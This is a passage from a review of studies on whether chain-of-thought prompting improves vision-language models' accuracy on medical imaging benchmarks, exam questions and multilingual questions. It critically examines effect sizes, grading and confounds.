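| 30% | 324 | 1.7 | ±3.3 | 8 of 18 |
| 45% | 486 | 2.0 | ±4.0 | 6 of 18 |

If the true effect were zero, the measured effect would fall within the margin 95% of the time. The losses of both Lingshu models, HuatuoGPT-Vision, InternVL3.5-30B and Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B exceed the margin under all three assumptions, as does the gain of Qwen3-VL-Thinking-8B. GPT-4.1's gain of about 14 questions is not distinguishable from zero.

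The direction of the effects also provides some evidence. If CoT prompting had no effect and each model were equally likely to score slightly higher or lower with it, 15 or more of the 18 models would score lower about 0.4% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because all 18 models answered the same questions and several belong to the same family.

Changed answers can be far more common than 30%. Khoramfar, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues (2026), in *Think More or Look Again?*, asked two models to distinguish glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, from tumours that had spread there, using MRI scans of 90 patients. In one test, they appended the word "Wait" to Qwen3.5-9B's response so that it kept writing before answering. This corrected 30 diagnoses and made 38 correct ones wrong. Three-quarters of the diagnoses therefore changed, which the net loss of 8.9 points does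 not show. That loss is also smaller than its standard error of 9.2 points.

The same calculation applies to Wu and colleagues' results. Averaging three runs reduces the randomness in how a model writes its responses, but not the randomness in which questions the benchmark contains. If 30% of marks change, the margin is about 5 points on the 451 test questions of VQA-RAD, and only InternVL3, Lingshu and Hulu-Med lost more than that. On all 127,995 questions of OmniMedVQA, the margin would be 0.3 points, so even Grok-4-fast's loss of 0.7 would exceed it. Neither team published confidence intervals.

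### Why models respond so differently

In *M3CoTBench*, CoT prompting had an effect close to zero on the four closed models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such models have more robust internal reasoning and follow instructions more closely. A simpler explanation for two of them is that they probably reasoned at length under either prompt, so the CoT prompt barely changed what they did. GPT-5 took 24.3 seconds per question when told to give only the answer and 26.6 seconds when told to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 14.2 and 21.6 seconds. GPT-5 also often left out the steps that the CoT prompt asked for.

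GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more informative. Both took under five seconds to answer directly and about 12 seconds with CoT prompting, so the prompt did change their output, but their accuracy hardly changed. Gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others, or the answer may have been settled before the reasoning began. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning* reports an example of the second possibility on non-medical images, where a small Qwen2.5-VL model was already highly confident in its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

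Closed models can also do worse with chain-of-thought prompting. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini lost 4.3 points on average and Gemini-3-Flash lost 5.1. More than half of Gemini's loss came from PMC-VQA; on the other four benchmarks, it lost an average of 2.8 points.

The two clearest gains from CoT prompting in *M3CoTBench* belong to the Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which their developers trained to write long reasoning without being asked. These gains do not compare reasoning with no reasoning, since the 8-billion-parameter version clearly reasoned under the direct prompt too, taking 35 seconds per question against half a second for the Instruct model of the same size. Under that prompt, it scored 3.0 points below the Instruct model, and the 30-billion version scored 2.7 below its Instruct counterpart. With CoT prompting, the Thinking models scored 1.5 and 0.8 points above the Instruct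 models' direct-prompt results. Perhaps an instruction to output only the answer conflicts with the Thinking models' training, and the CoT prompt removes the conflict. Jiang and colleagues similarly propose that asking for steps makes the models' reasoning more consistent.

Medical models had the largest losses in both studies, but some lost little. In *M3CoTBench*, the seven medical models lost 3.8 points on average, slightly less than the 4.3 points lost by the four general-purpose InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-Instruct models. LLaVA-Med lost almost nothing, but it scored only 29% to begin with, so its score had little room to fall. MedGemma-27B is a better counterexample because it wrote a great deal, taking 61 seconds per question instead of 2.6, and still lost only 0.6 points.

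The questions used in training may explain why Lingshu and Hulu-Med differ from MedGemma. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared 68 vision-language models on 45 public medical benchmarks. The Lingshu family and a related one, ClinFusion, scored 14.8 points above the average model on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, but only 4.5 points above it on 15 image benchmarks that were more specialised. The report attributes this to the large amount of radiology and pathology question answering in their training data. A model trained on many thousands of short question-and-answer pairs will do best when it answers in a word or two, and asking it for steps moves it away from the format it was trained on. Hulu-Med's results on SLAKE fit this explanation. Its direct score of 87.4% was the highest of the seven models, but with CoT prompting it scored 63.2%,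 below the general-purpose Qwen3-VL.

### Questions that need looking and questions that need inference

Theory predicts that CoT prompting works better for inference than for perception on medical images. The 13 tasks in *M3CoTBench* could be used to test this, but Jiang and colleagues publish accuracy only for the benchmark as a whole. They say diagnosis probably depends more on visual cues than on logical inference, which would explain the losses.

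*Sage-Med* comes closer to an answer, though it compares models rather than prompts. It covers four sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first. In all four pairs, the Thinking version did better on medical reasoning and on questions that need college-level knowledge, but worse on general medical image questions and on questions specific to one type of image or part of the body. The two versions share a base model but were trained differently, so the instruction to reason is not the only difference between them. Still, the consistent pattern fits what theory predicts.

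A broader comparison in the same report had a similar result. Eight reasoning models outscored 21 others by 16.0 points on knowledge questions and 9.6 points on medical reasoning, but the difference was 0.5 points across 22 benchmarks that mainly test perception. This is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different models, and the reasoning group includes GPT-6.2-Sol, one of OpenAI's newest.

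Models may do worse on simple recognition questions because they can encode what an image shows and then write something else. *MedProb* (2026) tested this with a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the numbers inside the network before the model writes anything. The probe beat the model's written answers mainly on yes/no questions about plain visual features, such as whether an organ is present or what kind of scan the image is. On radiology images, the model's reasoning often applied textbook logic correctly but to the wrong scan. On tissue images, it produced plausible but false descriptions. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. But 50 examples were enough for it to score above 71% on all three models tested, so the relevant information must have been fairly easy to find inside the network.

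### Nineteen findings, mostly absent

The third study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (Müller-Franzes, Jutz and colleagues, 2025), tested five open models on 22,349 images from 7,461 patients, using labels instead of written questions. The models had to mark each of 19 findings on chest radiographs as present or absent, detect tumour in patches of colon tissue, identify four kinds of lesion in colonoscopy images, judge from skin colour whether a newborn's jaundice needed treatment, and grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. They answered by filling in a machine-readable JSON template. The CoT prompt added only one sentence, "Explain your choices first."

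Chain-of-thought prompting lowered most models' accuracy on most tasks. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model with direct answering, did significantly worse on colon tissue, colonoscopy and eye disease. Gemma 3 improved on colonoscopy but did worse on the other tasks, and Llama 3.2 improved only on colon tissue. Mistral Small 3.1 was the exception, with significant gains on colon tissue, colonoscopy and eye disease.

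Phi-4 fell to zero or nearly zero on all five tasks because it wrote its explanation and then didn't produce valid JSON, and the software counted every such response as wrong. Random guessing would get about half of yes/no questions right, so a score of zero reflects the formatting failure and isn't evidence of how well Phi-4 diagnoses. The failure would still be a problem for a hospital that wants to feed the output into its records.

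The high scores on chest radiographs also need careful interpretation. Accuracy here is the share of all present-or-absent decisions that were right, and most of the 19 findings are presumably absent from any given film. If films show k findings on average, a program that always answers "no" scores 1 − k/19, which is 94.7% for one finding per film and 89.5% for two. This program would match Qwen2.5-VL's 90.4% if films averaged 1.8 findings, so Qwen2.5-VL could be reading the films well or hardly reading them at all. Llama 3.2's 22.8% suggests that it answers "yes" too often. Sensitivity, the share of present findings that a model reports, would distinguish these cases, but Müller-Franzes and colleagues report only accuracy.

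This matters for the CoT effect because a reasoning prompt may change how readily a model answers "yes". If the prompt makes a model mention more findings, accuracy can fall while sensitivity rises, and a doctor using the model for screening might prefer the less accurate version. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the clinical importance of each error, as one published colonoscopy example of a polyp shows. With direct answering, Mistral missed the polyp and reported an ulcer and an erosion, so it got one of four labels right. With reasoning, it found the polyp but also called it a tumour. If it also dropped the ulcer and the erosion, it got three of four labels right, but falsely reporting a tumour may do more harm than falsely reporting an ulcer or an erosion.

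The gains on colon tissue started from very low scores. With direct answering, Mistral scored 29.9% and Llama 34.5% on a yes/no task where guessing gives 50%. Phi-4 scored 69.6% on the same patches, and its score and Mistral's add up to almost exactly 100%. That would happen if about 70% of the patches shared one label, Phi-4 nearly always gave that answer, and Mistral nearly always gave the other. The published accuracies are not enough to confirm this. If so, Mistral's gain came from no longer giving the same answer nearly every time, and it may not have read the tissue any better.

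With so many images, chance seems an unlikely explanation for these results, but the reported statistics overstate the certainty. The 3,865 colonoscopy images come from only 80 patients, and images from one patient resemble one another. The reported 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL on chest films, 90.2% to 90.6%, is about as narrow as it would be if all 92,112 decisions were independent, but those decisions come from 4,848 films. Realistic intervals would be wider, especially for colonoscopy, where both Mistral and Gemma 3 gained.

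### Answer length, marking and familiar questions

A paired comparison isolates the effect of CoT only if the prompts otherwise match. Wu and colleagues asked for "a single word or phrase" in their direct prompt but set no limit on the length of the final answer in their CoT prompt. The reference answers in VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA are mostly a word or two long, so the direct prompt also specified the form of answer that would match them. Sadanandan and Behzadan avoided this problem in their text-only study by asking for a single letter in both prompts.

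The mismatch could explain part of Hulu-Med's losses. It lost between 12 and 24 points on the three benchmarks with free-text answers, compared with 5 on OmniMedVQA and 8 on PMC-VQA. But the mismatch can't explain the general pattern, because all seven models lost accuracy on OmniMedVQA, where they only had to pick an option. Their average loss there was 5.8 points, about the same as on the other benchmarks, and Lingshu's largest loss by far was on OmniMedVQA.

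To handle differences in answer length, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B each extract the final answer from every response and judge whether it matched the reference, then averaged the two verdicts. This method allows more variation in wording than exact matching does, but no person checked the verdicts, and GPT-4o had also written the questions. The final answer is harder to identify in a page of reasoning about several diagnoses than in a one-word response, so extraction errors occur mainly in CoT responses and could make the effect of CoT look better or worse than it is. This is another reason that effects of a point or less are too small to trust.

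Each of the three teams also tried only one CoT prompt. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiment, removing the instructions from the direct prompt lowered accuracy nearly as much as asking for reasoning did, so a different wording could reverse many of the smaller effects. But the studies' other weaknesses differ. Wu and colleagues did not match answer lengths, Jiang and colleagues relied on automatic graders, and Müller-Franzes and colleagues required a format that a long response can easily break. All three still found mostly losses with CoT, so it is less likely that any one of these flaws is responsible.

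These comparisons all use images from public datasets, which may also have been in the models' training data. A model that was trained on a test question can reproduce the answer when asked directly, but reasoning first may lead it to a different answer. Memorisation would then make CoT prompting look worse than it is on new patients, and models trained on medical question sets would be the most affected.

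*M3CoTBench* partly tests whether memorisation explains these losses, because it used new questions but existing images. Lingshu-7B had no advantage when answering directly (50.0% against 51.3% for Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B), yet it still lost 7.9 points with chain-of-thought prompting. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of its losses, although it could have memorised the labels of some images. Scans that have never been public provide a better test.

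### Where reasoning helped

Khoramfar and colleagues' 90 brain scans meet that condition because they came from the records of four hospitals. The researchers switched the models' built-in reasoning on or off rather than changing the prompt, and the weights stayed the same. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of each tumour type that the model identified correctly, so a model gains nothing by always naming the same type. When the models received both kinds of MRI scan at once, Qwen3.5-9B scored 58.9% with or without reasoning, but reasoning raised the median response from 194 to 3,913 tokens and the time from 12 to 173 seconds. With reasoning on, InternVL3.5-8B rose from 54.4% to 65.6%.

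That gain is the largest in any of the paired medical tests with published figures, but it amounts to 10 patients. If reasoning changed whether the answer was marked correct for 30 to 50% of the patients, the standard error is between 6 and 7.5 points, and an 11-point gain could be due to chance. When the researchers showed the two kinds of scan one after the other, built-in reasoning lowered both models' scores.

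When InternVL3.5-8B answered directly, it nearly always diagnosed metastasis, so it recognised 89% of the brain metastases but only 20% of the glioblastomas. In a test outside diagnosis, the models that gained most from reasoning had a similar bias. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether commercial models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed, in a fast mode and in a reasoning mode. Grok and Gemini, which tended to answer "right" in fast mode, gained 32.5 and 21.4 points from reasoning. GPT was already nearly perfect and lost 3.7 points. Claude, which confused up with down, improved only slightly.

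Together with Mistral's results on colon tissue, this suggests that reasoning helps when a model's direct answer is a default given regardless of the image. Describing the image first may make the model consider other options. This does not always hold, since Qwen3.5-9B had the same bias on the brain scans, recognising 18% of the glioblastomas, and reasoning did not improve its balanced accuracy. Researchers can easily check whether a model's direct answers are heavily skewed towards one option. If they are, a gain from CoT prompting may reflect a correction of that skew more than the value of reasoning.

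None of the three prompt studies includes a model from the second half of 2026, and the newest models may read images much better. On *Sage-Med*'s medical localization test, GPT-6.2-Sol scored 64.3%, while the other seven reasoning models averaged 7.8%. Fewer misreadings would remove one source of the losses from CoT, but better vision also raises direct-answer scores. *Sage-Med* tested GPT-6.2-Sol only with reasoning, so the effect of CoT on this model can't be calculated from its results.

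## Examination questions and written cases, where gains are often reported

Medical examination questions and published teaching cases usually pair an image with a written history, which may include the patient's age, symptoms, past illnesses and test results. Most questions in the image benchmarks have no such history. A model given a history can work out part of the answer from text and depends less on reading the image correctly, so CoT prompting should help more. Several studies of written cases do report gains from CoT prompting, whereas the benchmark comparisons found mostly losses.

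### What a model can answer from the history

Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, measured how much the text contributes to accuracy. They used 945 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a picture, a question and five possible answers. Some questions were just "What is the diagnosis?", while others included a detailed history. GPT-4V Turbo, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, scored 63% with text and image, 48% with text alone and 37% with the image alone. Guessing would score 20%, and the journal's readers averaged 49%.

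The researchers sorted the cases by question length and divided them into ten equal groups. GPT-4V Turbo's accuracy rose by about 10% in relative terms from each group to the next, so it more than doubled from the shortest questions to the longest. Readers did no better on the longer questions. In the most informative cases, the model scored as well without the image as with it. One question described a rash under ultraviolet light, and the model answered "erythrasma", a skin infection that doctors identify with an ultraviolet lamp, from the text alone. Given the image, the model missed a case of pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone, that 79% of readers recognised.

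Misleading text can also reduce accuracy. Buckley and colleagues took the 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong diagnosis suggested by an invented colleague. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% of cases. With an invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%. Selecting only correct answers slightly inflated the starting accuracy, since some were presumably lucky guesses, but luck can't explain why the model chose the suggested diagnosis so often.

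Under CoT prompting, a false sentence in the model's own description might override the image in the same way. The comparison is loose because a colleague's opinion carries some authority that a model's own description may lack. GPT-4V Turbo is also three years old.

Newer models still do worse when a question has an image. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude models, in 12 configurations, on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 specialty-entry examinations. The best configuration scored 94.8%. When the models received the image, their odds of answering an image question correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions. Without the image, the odds were about a ninth. If accuracy on the other questions were 95%, those ratios would correspond to about 86%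 with the image and 68% without it, so many image questions can evidently be answered without the image.

Scores this high also leave little for CoT prompting to improve. All 12 configurations were right on the same 668 of the 828 questions that García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón could compare with human results. The configurations included GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort.

In ophthalmology, the review *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding* likewise found several studies that reported much higher diagnostic accuracy with full clinical information than with images alone. It warns that examination studies may overestimate how well models would do in practice.

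### A gain measured in rubric points

Yin, Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of reasoning prompts on examination questions with images, published in the *British Journal of Ophthalmology*. Ophthalmology Times describes the design and main results in *Reasoning prompts sharpen multimodal AI on bilingual ophthalmology exam questions* (2026). The team used 316 questions, each with a clinical vignette and an image. Of these, 175 were in English from a course for eye specialists, and 141 were in Chinese from an examination for senior doctors. Three vision-language models answered the questions with and without a reasoning prompt. The results are given as mean total scores.

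| Model | English, off | English, on | Change | Chinese, off | Chinese, on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 20.77 | 23.97 | +3.20 | 19.95 | 22.00 | +2.05 |
| CLM-V | 14.97 | 16.07 | +1.10 | 9.03 | 10.27 | +1.24 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 10.83 | 12.60 | +1.77 | 11.05 | 13.30 | +2.25 |

All six scores rose. An automated grader, supplemented by experts, scored each response on accuracy, synthesis of the data, logic, analysis of the options and safety, so the scores don't show what share of questions each model answered correctly. Ophthalmology Times doesn't report that share or the maximum score. It also reports no significance test for the prompts, and describes performance with reasoning as "numerically higher" in most settings, a phrase that researchers tend to use when a difference may be due to chance.

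A response that discusses every option can earn points for option analysis even if its final answer is unchanged. Suppose each of the five items carried up to five points. ChatGPT-5 could then gain its 3.20 points in English by scoring 0.8 higher on each of the four items other than accuracy, with no change in its answers. But if a right answer earned full marks on all five items and a wrong answer earned nothing, the same gain would require a net 12.8% of the answers to change from wrong to right. Under these assumptions, the published totals could reflect either no gain in accuracy or a large one.

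Grading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because a model can choose the right answer and explain it wrongly. The review *The Role of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* describes models that do this, making errors about the image in their explanations. A rubric could catch these errors if the grader checks each statement against the image. The rubric score needs to be separate from accuracy, because combining them hides which one has changed. The experts agreed closely with one another and ranked ChatGPT-5 highest, but they compared models rather than prompts, so their evaluation doesn't show the effect of prompting.

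### Selected cases and longer prompts

Other reported gains have different problems. *Evaluating a Multi-Modal Large Language Model for Ophthalmology Triage* (2025) describes a pilot at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore. The hospital's 56 real records were too sparse to test a model on, so the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 synthetic cases modelled on them. Two ophthalmologists corrected the cases and chose a type of image to suit each final diagnosis. A language model proposed a diagnosis from the text, and a vision-language model with only half a billion parameters then combined that diagnosis with the image.

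The researchers scored each diagnosis by its distance from the correct one in SNOMED CT, a hierarchy of medical terms in which related conditions are close together. The mean distance was 6.35 with text alone and 5.23 with the image added, but the difference was not statistically significant. They tried CoT prompting on only 14 cases, where it reduced the distance significantly. For chronic angle-closure glaucoma, the average distance fell from 12.2 to 1.4.

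However, the researchers had picked those 14 cases partly because the first image-assisted diagnosis was far from correct. If a model's output varies from run to run, its worst results will tend to improve on a second attempt whatever the prompt, through regression to the mean. Repeating the original prompt on the same 14 cases would have shown how much of the improvement this effect explains. The CoT prompt also told the model what to look for, such as changes in the retinal vessels and optic disc, so it supplied some expertise along with the request to reason. The study reports a top-diagnosis accuracy of 0.57 for the full system and 0.28 for text alone, which match 8 and 4 correct answers out of 14.

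The largest gains come from a 2025 experiment on PMC-VQA, the benchmark of figures from journal articles. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 72.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 52.7% to 69.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 48.0% to 67.3% for GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues had found a loss of 5.6 points for GPT-4o mini on the same benchmark. Patient histories can't explain the difference, because PMC-VQA questions don't normally include them.

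The prompts are a more likely explanation. The experiment included a baseline without step-by-step reasoning, but its CoT prompts were about 600 tokens long and the baseline prompts about 260. The longer prompts led the model through the type of scan, its orientation, the anatomy and the elimination of wrong options. The researchers also tried many wordings and reported only those that scored best. If they chose the wordings using the same questions as the final test, the scores would be higher than on new questions. The sample was also small, at a stated 100 questions per model, and Gemini's score of 72.48% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 100. The experiment is evidence that a detailed, tuned prompt can beat a shorter one, but not that reasoning accounts for the difference.

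Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, avoided several of these problems. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs and short histories of 300 mouth lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. With every prompt, the model gave ranked diagnoses with probabilities, and the main measure was whether the first-ranked diagnosis was right. The model scored 49% with direct answering and 55% with CoT prompting, while two specialists scored 61%. With a third prompt, the model criticised its first diagnosis and then kept or revised it, and again scored 49%.

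The 6-point gain amounts to 18 patients. Its 95% margin of error depends on how often the two prompts led to different marks. The margin would be about 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain, if the marks differed for 30% of the lesions, and 5.1 points if they differed for 20%. Hassanein and colleagues also describe the cases as consecutive, yet exactly 60 fell into each of five disease categories, which would be very unlikely without further selection.

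Even if the gain is real, the study did not quite compare reasoning with no reasoning. The CoT prompt instructed Gemini to reason silently and output only the diagnoses, and the model probably reasons before answering a direct prompt too. The histories also described each lesion's size, colour, borders and surface, so a clinician had already put much of the image into words. Wu and colleagues think CoT prompting usually goes wrong at that stage.

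### The same cases with images or with written findings

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, came closer to separating the image from the text. They presented each of 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology* in two forms, one with the patient's history and the images, and the other with the history and a written description of the findings. The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis, and the CoT prompt added "Please think step by step for the provided case." Three radiologists independently judged each diagnosis, and the majority judgment was final.

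The main purpose was to look for racial and sex bias, so the team ran every case with eight combinations of race and sex, three times each. Averaging the published accuracies over the eight combinations gives the following:

| Model | Input with the history | Basic prompt (%) | CoT prompt (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Written findings | 81.6 | 81.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | Images | 49.7 | 49.7 | less than 0.1 |
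| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written findings | 55.0 | 55.2 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Images | 25.1 | 25.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written findings | 55.4 | 54.9 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Images | 26.4 | 26.2 | −0.2 |

Replacing the images with written findings raised accuracy by 29 to 32 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed accuracy by half a point at most, and statistical tests showed no difference between prompts with either images or written findings. These are hard cases with a history, a long list of possible diagnoses and often several findings to combine, so they should suit CoT prompting well. The models were limited mainly by what they could extract from the images. Part of the gap may come from the quality of the descriptions, since a published description can point out the important finding that a model would otherwise have to identify in the images.

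The basic prompt allowed reasoning, however. GPT-5 reasons before it answers unless a user limits that reasoning, and the other two models could write an explanation before naming a diagnosis. The result shows that adding "think step by step" to an open request makes little difference to these models, but not what would happen if they had to answer in a few words.

Horiuchi and colleagues also reported less bias under CoT prompting. They found ten significant differences by race or sex under the basic prompt, four under a prompt that asked the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none under CoT prompting. But they made 288 comparisons in total without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 would be significant by chance even if the models had no bias, which matches the total they found. This is weak evidence that CoT prompting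 reduces bias.

*Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found little difference between OpenAI's fast and reasoning modes. The study used 226 questions about 78 teaching cases. Retina specialists had sorted the questions by whether answering them required the image.

| Mode | Image needed (151 questions) | Image not needed (75 questions) |
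|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 Instant | 70.2% | 86.7% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking | 72.8% | 86.7% |

The gain appeared in the first column, for image questions, rather than in the second, where it would be expected if reasoning helped mainly with text. But it amounted to only four of the 151 image questions, or 2.6 points. The two modes chose different answers on about 30 of these questions, so the standard error could be as high as 3.6 points, which is larger than the gain. The modes may also differ in ways other than reasoning. Gu and colleagues ran every question three times and counted the majority answer, which was sensible because one of the three answers differed from the other two on roughly 40% of questions.

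### Whether the text explains the disagreement

With an informative history, a model can often reach the diagnosis without the image, so misreading the image should reduce accuracy less. In the formula for the CoT effect, the history raises both b and b′, the accuracies after a wrong reading, and writing the misreading down is then likely to do less harm. A history that calls for several inferences could also widen the gap between a and a′, the accuracies after a correct reading. CoT prompting therefore plausibly does less harm on written cases than on images alone.

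Written information in the questions doesn't explain the reported gains. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiment, MedGemma-4B lost 5.7 points with chain-of-thought prompting on examination questions that had no images. Horiuchi and colleagues found no gain even when the models had both a history and written findings, and the largest gains came from PMC-VQA, which has no histories. The clearest gains come from studies that changed something besides the reasoning or could reward it directly. Yin and colleagues used a rubric that gave points for analysis, the Singapore team retried cases that had gone badly, and the PMC-VQA prompts included extra guidance. These choices explain more of the disagreement between studies than the text does. Hassanein and colleagues' result is the most likely to be a real gain, but it comes from a single model and its margin is uncertain.

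Yin and colleagues could answer part of the question by counting how many final answers matched the key under each prompt in the responses they already have. To test the role of the text itself, researchers would need each case in three versions: image alone, image with history, and history with written findings. A model whose built-in reasoning can be switched off would answer each version twice, once with only a final answer and once with reasoning before a final answer in the same format. Both prompts should contain the same medical guidance, and graders should see only the final answer.

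The quantity of interest is how much the CoT effect differs with and without the history. Estimating this difference takes many cases because it combines the noise of two comparisons. If the prompts lead to different marks on 30% of questions and the two effects vary independently, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6/n) for n cases. Researchers would need about 1,900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The 945 Image Challenge cases would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points.

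## Differences between languages

A vision-language model may read a chest film less well when a radiologist asks about it in Thai instead of English, but the effect of CoT could still be the same in both languages. This would be the case if the model scored 5 points lower in Thai both with and without CoT. Nearly all the evidence concerns the overall drop in performance between languages, rather than differences in the CoT effect.

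### The same images in eight languages

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked five models about the same images in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Thai, Arabic and Bulgarian. All the questions were yes/no or multiple choice, which keeps differences in phrasing from affecting the scores. Averaged over the models and four kinds of task, accuracy was highest in English (67.7%), followed by Spanish (65.2%), and lowest in Arabic (62.2%).

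| Task | Test questions | English (%) | English minus the mean of the other seven (points) | Best minus worst language (points) | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a finding | 366 | 74.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 | Japanese |
| Describing its attributes, such as side or size | 118 | 69.2 | 4.6 | 8.1 | French |
| Comparing earlier and later images | 268 | 59.3 | 3.9 | 5.2 | Arabic |
| Combining an image with clinical text | 284 | 68.1 | 5.1 | 8.1 | Arabic |

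The gap between English and the average of the other languages varies only from 3.6 to 5.1 points across the tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss depends strongly on the task, but they base this on the spread between the best and worst languages. The best and worst of eight scores will differ by chance even if language has no effect, and they will differ more on 118 questions than on 366. Without French, the spread for attributes would be 5.6 points.

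The difference between models is clearer. The two closed models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 76.0% in English and at most 3.5 points less in any other language. The three open models averaged 62.3% in English and up to 8.2 points less in other languages. On questions that combine an image with text, InternVL3.5-14B fell from 56.7% in English to 40.1% in Arabic. On the attribute questions, GPT-5.4-mini answered two more correctly in Arabic than in English.

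In the usual architecture, the encoder doesn't receive the question, so the visual tokens are the same whatever language the question is in. The losses must therefore arise later, when the language model interprets the question, relates it to the visual tokens or selects an answer. If a model recognises an enlarged heart when asked in English but misses it when asked in Bulgarian, the encoder has probably preserved the finding, unless the English answer was a lucky guess.

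### Translation and marking

Some of the measured loss may come from the translations. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate, then had GPT-5.4 correct the medical terms and members of their research group with medical and linguistic training review each item. On the recognition and attribute questions taken from VQA-RAD, GPT-5.4 changed about 37% of the Spanish drafts and 73% to 84% of the Japanese ones. *HealMed* (2026), a text-only medical benchmark in nine languages, measured how such corrections can affect scores. Medical experts revised machine translations that they had already rated above 4.7 out of 5 on average. The revisions still shifted multiple-choice and sentence-comparison scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. These shifts are comparable to the losses that Wang and colleagues attribute to language.

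GPT-4o answered medical examination questions from some countries more accurately in the original language than in English. *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 568 questions with images from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, and had clinicians check the English translations. On the Brazilian questions, GPT-4o scored 75% in Portuguese and 67% in English. It also did better in Japanese than in English on the Japanese questions. On the Israeli questions, however, it scored 58% in Hebrew and 63% in English.

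WorldMedQA-V is one of Wang and colleagues' sources, and it has 568 questions, the same number as their full set of image-and-text questions before they split it for testing. If these are the same questions, the Japanese version of an originally Japanese question is a translation of a translation, which could help explain why scores on that task were 6.3 points lower in Japanese than in English. Removing the images from WorldMedQA-V typically changed the GPT models' accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so a loss on such questions may reflect trouble with the text more than with the image.

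The way answers are marked can create a larger artificial gap in accuracy between languages than translation does. In *Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?*, Yudhistira, Malik and Yudistira (2026) used a small translation model to translate 2,248 VQA-RAD questions into Indonesian and tested seven open models. When an answer had to match the reference exactly, accuracy was about 25 points lower in Indonesian than in English. When the software also accepted listed equivalents, such as "left" for "kiri", the gap shrank to about 8 points. Unlisted synonyms may explain part of the remaining gap, since the list covers only 14 groups of terms. Translation errors may also contribute, since no radiologist checked the translations.

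### Shifting a question towards English inside the model

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss without retraining the models. Their method changes the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. Take a question in Thai. At a chosen middle layer, the network represents the last token of the input as a long list of numbers, h, which also carries information from the image and the rest of the question. The English version of the same question produces a different list. For each question in a calibration set, the researchers subtract one from the other:

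δ = h(English) − h(Thai)

Averaging δ over all the calibration questions for one task gives a general correction from Thai to English. The researchers also group the questions by part of the body and by a second feature, such as the type of finding, and average δ within each group. For a new Thai question, the method picks the most similar group on each of these two features. It adds the general correction to the average of the two group corrections to get a vector v, and replaces h with

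h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + 0.1v) / ‖h + 0.1v‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. The formula shifts h slightly toward English and then restores its original length. The model continues from h′ as usual.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the three open models, four tasks and seven languages, using questions left out of the calibration set. Scores improved in 80 of the 84 combinations and stayed the same in the other four. The average gain was 2.4 points, which closes about two-fifths of these models' average gap to English. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for Qwen3.5-9B in Bulgarian on questions combining images and text.

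The consistent direction is good evidence that the change helps, although the 84 combinations reuse the same questions and are not independent tests. Why it helps is less certain. In the best case, the model reached 69.0% in Bulgarian against 64.8% in English, which is surprising if the method only restores what the model could do in English. Chance may explain part of the difference, or the group corrections may give the model a useful hint about the kind of question. Adding a random vector of the same size would test whether the direction towards English matters. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers and to paired English questions, so a hospital could not use it with a closed model.

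### Reasoning about Polish examination questions

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with and without reasoning on medical image questions in Polish. The 286 questions come from the examinations that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. The researchers also removed the image, the question or both to see which part of the input the models used.

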